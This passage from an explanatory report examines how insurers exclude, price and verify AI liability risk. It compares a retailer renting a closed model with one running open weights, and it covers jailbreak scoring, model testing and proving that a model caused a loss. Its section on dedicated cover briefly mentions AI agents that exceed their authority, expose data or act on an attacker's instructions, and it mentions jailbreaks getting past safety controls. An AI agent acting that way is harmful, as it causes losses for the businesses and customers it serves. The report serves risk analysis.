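- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a general liability policy if they arise out of generative AI. (Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and some copyright claims.)
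- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy for products and completed work.

The forms define generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. Retailer A's closed model and Retailer B's open-weight model both fit that definition, which does not depend on who trained the model, where it runs, whether anyone can download it or whether it has a filter. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* adds that the definitions in insurers' filings do not distinguish a company's internal AI tools from AI services it buys.

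These forms may matter less to a retailer than to many other businesses, because general liability policies rarely covered stolen refunds or leaked records in the first place. They would matter if an agent told a customer it was safe to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injured someone.

It is unclear how many policies contain the exclusions. Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, says more than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 4,078 filing records by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. The number of records is much larger than the number of groups partly because it counts each state separately.

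Regulators have rarely objected to the forms. Trout and colleagues say regulators had approved over 80% of them, while Big "I"'s article on filing trends reports an approval rate of just over 41% for early 2026. The article also reports that regulators had rejected less than 1%, so many of the remaining filings were probably still under review. Insurers can choose whether to use an approved form. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

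The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for professional liability and company directors' policies. It removes cover for claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity", which, read literally, includes criminals. Suppose a thief uses an open-weight model to break into Retailer A's systems, and A's customers sue. An insurer with this exclusion could argue that it owes nothing, even though A's AI had no part in the theft. Misuse of open weights would then reduce A's cover without changing its premium.

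### Dedicated AI cover

The insurers that sell AI cover mostly differ in which losses they emphasise. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds that Munich Re emphasises declining model performance in its public materials, while Armilla emphasises hallucination and broader AI liability. The comparison relies on what insurers say publicly, so it may overstate what the contracts would pay.

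Munich Re's aiSure, which dates from 2018, pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Open weights should make accuracy easier to insure because a provider cannot suddenly change B's model, though the model can still do worse if customers start asking different questions.

A new policy from the insurer Cowbell fits the two retailers better. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that it will be available from 1 January 2027 to American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf. The policy applies to an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authority, exposing data or acting on an attacker's instructions. It can cover lawsuits and money lost through manipulation, so it would help with the stolen refunds that other policies may not cover.

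The policy covers usage charges that thieves run up with stolen API keys. This coverage is mainly useful to A, because B does not pay a provider for each request.

The limit of about $50 million on today's dedicated policies is ample for a small retailer. A sublimit, which caps what a policy pays for one kind of loss, is more likely to leave the retailer with uncovered losses. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, says insurers typically attach sublimits or conditions when they extend existing policies to generative AI. If a retailer had a $1 million cyber policy with a $50,000 sublimit for AI, it would pay $150,000 of a $200,000 AI loss itself.

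### What insurers ask about the model

Insurers often ask nothing about AI. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, the insurance adviser Joerg Proeve writes that insurers price standard professional liability cover for technology companies on revenue, headcount, sector and past claims, even when they add an AI endorsement. Retailers A and B would pay the same on that basis. According to Sellers, in *Your client's staff are pasting data into ChatGPT*, British cyber insurers have no standard question about how clients use AI. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* reports that the American insurer Philadelphia Indemnity does ask what percentage of revenue comes from AI software or services. Both retailers could answer zero, because they sell goods.

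*AI Software*, an online application form that names no insurer, comes closer to asking about open weights. One yes-or-no question asks whether the applicant develops its own models, fine-tunes third-party or open-source ones, or relies on models that a third party hosts. A would answer yes because it rents a hosted model. B could truthfully answer no if it runs its downloaded model unchanged, since it would be doing none of those things. But a company that had heavily retrained an open-weight model would also answer yes, so an underwriter could not base a sensible surcharge on the answer.

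The form also asks whether the applicant's customers can retrain or modify models, which is a better question about control. None of the visible questions cover filters or a model's country of origin, but more questions may appear as the applicant answers.

Testudo, which sells generative AI cover with backing from Lloyd's of London, considers who provides the model. Its chief executive told Ross (2026) that it can quote a price within an hour from broad facts about a business, how it uses AI and its "base model provider". He did not explain which providers make cover more expensive. Testudo bases its underwriting on AI lawsuits, so a provider's effect on the price could reflect how often people sue that provider more than how easily they can jailbreak its model.

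Before its launch, Testudo also said it would not cover developers and vendors that customise foundation models to build AI products. Of these insurers' public statements, this comes closest to a penalty for open weights, but the rule is about modification. It would not obviously apply to B if B used the model it downloaded unchanged, and it could apply to a software vendor that fine-tuned a closed model.

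In Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here — and Insurers Are Learning to Write the Rules* (2026), Westfield Specialty says it researches the underlying models, whether they are "public like Gemini and ChatGPT" or private. Its public category includes closed models, so the distinction does not separate open weights from closed ones. In the same article, Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB define AI broadly enough to cover any statistical model that produces an output or acts autonomously.

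Cowbell comes closest to pricing the deployed system. In 2026 it added three AI scores to its existing cyber ratings, covering how well a business can see what its AI is doing, how reliable and autonomous the AI is, and how well the business governs it. The company compares judging AI risk from a model's benchmark scores to predicting a driver's accidents from an engine blueprint. The scores reflect resistance to hidden instructions and dependence on outside suppliers, so B's choice of model could still affect them indirectly. Cowbell's announcement includes no claims data showing that the scores predict losses.

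Five web searches and a search of insurance news, up to December 2026, found no separate rate for open-weight models. These searches did not cover application forms, rating plans or policy wordings from Armilla, AIUC (the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company), Testudo or Munich Re, so one of these companies could have such a rate in unpublished documents.

### What an insurer could verify

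Closed and open-weight models leave an insurer with different gaps in its knowledge.

| What the insurer wants to know | Closed model that A rents | Open weights that B runs |
|---|---|---|
| How the model behaves | It can send prompts but cannot inspect the weights | It can inspect and test its own copy |
| Whether the model has changed since the test | It depends on the provider's word | It can compare B's files with the copy it tested |
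| Whether filters are on | The provider could confirm the status of its own filters | It has to inspect B's settings or test B's agent |
| How much the agent does | The provider may have independent records | It depends mainly on B's logs |

A provider's records are valuable because A cannot edit them to get a lower premium. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers ask providers which model version a customer uses, whether its content filter is on, how often the provider blocks the customer's requests and which tools the customer's agent calls. Cloud companies already share similar information with cyber insurers, but for AI this is still a proposal. It would fail where a provider had agreed not to keep the customer's traffic.

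With B, the insurer can be surer about the model but less sure about its use. It could test a copy of the weights and record their hash, a short code, computed from a file, that changes if anyone alters the file. If B's copy later gives the same code, B has the same weights, but this does not prove that the agent is using that copy or that B has left its filter on. B could also report 50,000 conversations when it had 100,000, which would halve its apparent exposure. The insurer has some ways to check, such as the refund records kept by the company that processes B's card payments.

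A's version may also be retired. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, according to FurtherAI's *Standalone Underwriting AI vs. AI Built Into the Workbench*. An insurer that tested A's agent at the start of a one-year policy could be covering a different model for most of the year.

An insurer might learn the most about a business that rents an open-weight model from a host, because it could test the weights itself and ask the host for usage records. A surcharge on all open-weight models would raise this business's premium, even though its arrangement is easier to verify than either retailer's.

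Insurers may not receive information even when it exists. Proeve says policyholders worry that an insurer will use their internal data against them in a claim dispute. Insurers can also have a reason not to look for problems. Proeve learned at a cyber insurance business that an insurer may be sued if it finds a weakness in a client's network and does nothing about it.

### Gallagher Re's warning about restricted models

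In June 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned about powerful models that outsiders cannot test, citing Mythos, which Anthropic had released only to vetted partners. Pocock, who introduced Gallagher Re's report, calls such restricted models a fourth category, alongside open-source, open-weight and fully proprietary ones. In Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, he said that insurers without independent access could end up charging for uncertainty instead of risk.

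Any insurer can download and test open weights, which is an argument for treating them more favourably. An insurer might quote customer A a higher price than customer B if it knew only that A's losses would average between $200 and $800 and B's between $350 and $450, even if both were most likely to cost $400.

The warning is too strong if it means that nobody can evaluate a restricted model. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) notes that AISI had tested Mythos. An insurer can also test A's finished agent through its chat window, without access to the weights. The warning applies most to a business that uses a restricted model and refuses to let its insurer test the system built on it.

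Gallagher Re's criticism of benchmarks is more relevant to the retailers. The firm argues that standard benchmarks were not meant to predict real losses, and that many models now score too close to the maximum for the results to separate good risks from bad. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scores about 95% on a test of advanced scientific knowledge, but an insurer can infer very little from that about how the model will treat a false refund claim. Gallagher Re also warns that developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable.

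Insurers can afford broader testing if they use each result for many policies. Gallagher Re reports that running one set of general tests on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000. That is about ten times the $500 premium in the textbook example, but about $5 per policy if an insurer uses the result for 1,000 policies. The result would cover only the model, so the insurer would still have to check each customer's filters and permissions.

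### From a jailbreak score to a price

To turn a jailbreak score into an expected loss, an insurer needs several other numbers:

Expected misuse claims = attacks per year × share that succeed × share of successes that become claims × average claim

Suppose criminals make 100 serious attempts a year to get money or data from Retailer A's agent, and 2% succeed. One success in 20 leads to a claim, because the retailer doesn't notice the others or they cost less than its deductible. If the average claim is $3,000, the expected cost is 100 × 0.02 × 0.05 × $3,000 = $300 a year.

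If 4% of attacks on B's agent succeed and everything else is the same, B's expected cost is $600. But criminals might share news of an easy target and attack B twice as often, which would raise the cost to $1,200. Or B might cap refunds, which would halve its average claim and bring the cost back from $600 to $300. The jailbreak score is the same in all three cases.

| Number needed | Evidence that exists | Main weakness |
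|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that succeed | Jailbreak tests and simulated attacks | Results depend heavily on the attacks chosen |
| Attacks per year | Providers' and deployers' own records | Insurers have no public count for ordinary businesses |
| Share of successes that become claims | A small number of claims and lawsuits | Many losses never lead to either |
| Average claim | Costs of similar incidents without AI | An agent may repeat a mistake many times before anyone stops it |

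Claim size has the best data, although Trout and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents rarely give exact costs. Attack frequency probably has the weakest data. A provider's count of blocked requests could help, but it would include harmless requests blocked by mistake and miss attacks that the filter didn't recognise.

Suppose the insurer has A's average claim right, but each of the other three numbers could be three times too high or too low. Because these errors compound, the true expected cost could be anywhere from about $11 to $8,100 a year.

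Proeve has not seen anyone publicly demonstrate every step from a test result to a price. Testudo is more optimistic. Its representatives told Insurance Times that other insurers call the market impossible for lack of data, but that Testudo has the data. Its lawsuit records should help it estimate liability claims, but they will be less useful for stolen refunds, which rarely reach court.

An insurer could test the chain directly by recording each customer's score and tracking who later claims. If 1% of businesses with good scores and 2% of those with bad scores made a claim each year, the insurer would need about 2,300 businesses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year (at the usual 5% significance threshold). Few insurers are likely to have that many customers, since Proeve describes the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover as immaterial.

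By the time the claims arrived, many of the businesses would also have changed their models. Insurers would get an answer sooner if they pooled their scores and claims, and the comparison would be clearer if some of the businesses ran the same open weights throughout.

### When the insurer is also the examiner

AIUC bases its insurance prices on how safe a system is and also arranges the audits against its own standard, according to Fortune (2025). Armilla also evaluates AI systems, and Proeve reports that it uses more than 500 evaluations in its underwriting. Proeve objects that test results are not independent when the insurer produces them.

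An insurer does have one good reason to test honestly, since it loses money if it passes dangerous systems. That reason is weaker if the company selling the policy does not pay the claims. According to Proeve, AIUC's cover is written on behalf of Beazley, a larger insurer. If AIUC's income depended mainly on how many policies it sold, it could gain from generous scores while Beazley paid for the resulting losses. The two companies could reduce that conflict by making AIUC's pay depend on claims.

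An insurer that controls the test could also give a customer an unfairly low score to justify a higher premium, and the customer would have trouble proving the score wrong. Open weights offer some protection, since B could ask another tester to repeat the test on the same model and settings. A could do the same if its provider had not changed the model or its safeguards in the meantime.

Proeve would like an independent organisation to sit between insurers and their customers, as a credit rating agency sits between lenders and borrowers. CSIS similarly proposes independent, government-licensed verifiers. A tester independent of the insurer could still have a conflict of interest, because someone has to pay it. Bond issuers pay the main credit rating agencies, which gave high ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. A tester that depended on fees from AI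 deployers could face similar pressure.

A group of competing insurers could instead pay for a shared AI testing body, much as American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. The body's income would not depend on whether B passed, and the insurers could check its scores against their combined claims.

### Proving that the model caused the loss

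Some policies may exclude failures of the underlying model, as Trout and colleagues recommend for now. The insurer then has to work out whether the model or the retailer's own software caused a loss. Trout and colleagues say this is often impossible without detailed logs.

Suppose a retailer's AI agent tells hundreds of customers that they have 90 days to return a product, when the real limit is 30. The model may have invented the 90-day limit, or the retailer may have given it an outdated policy document. An investigator would recover the agent's instructions, the customers' messages and any documents the agent retrieved, then run the same questions through the model without the retailer's software.

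Repeating the test once would prove little, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the bare model, given the correct policy, made the mistake in 2 of 100 attempts, and the retailer's full system made it in 60 of 100, the retailer's software would be the more likely cause. The investigator still could not be sure of the cause in any single conversation. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li identifies thin records and unpredictable behaviour as the central difficulty in underwriting AI agents.

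If B kept the exact weights, settings and logs, its insurer can recreate the system months later. A's insurer may not be able to, because the provider may have retired the model or retrained its classifiers. If B kept no logs, however, its insurer cannot tell from the weights what the agent read or what it told customers.

Poor records can help the policyholder. American courts generally expect the insurer to prove that an exclusion applies, so an insurer that cannot show that the model caused the loss may have to pay. The insurer could avoid this by making good logs a condition of cover, in which case a retailer should check that it can meet the condition before buying the policy.

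A failed safeguard also raises a problem of policy wording. In *Chinese AI models discussed bioweapons after safety controls failed*, Rosanes (2026) reports that Moonshot stayed silent for six weeks after a warning about a jailbreak, and that cyber and technology policies do not yet address the questions this raises. If someone used that jailbreak on B's agent, the insurer might blame the model, while B might blame its own missing filter to keep its cover. B would then be relying on the same weakness the insurer might have used to justify a surcharge.
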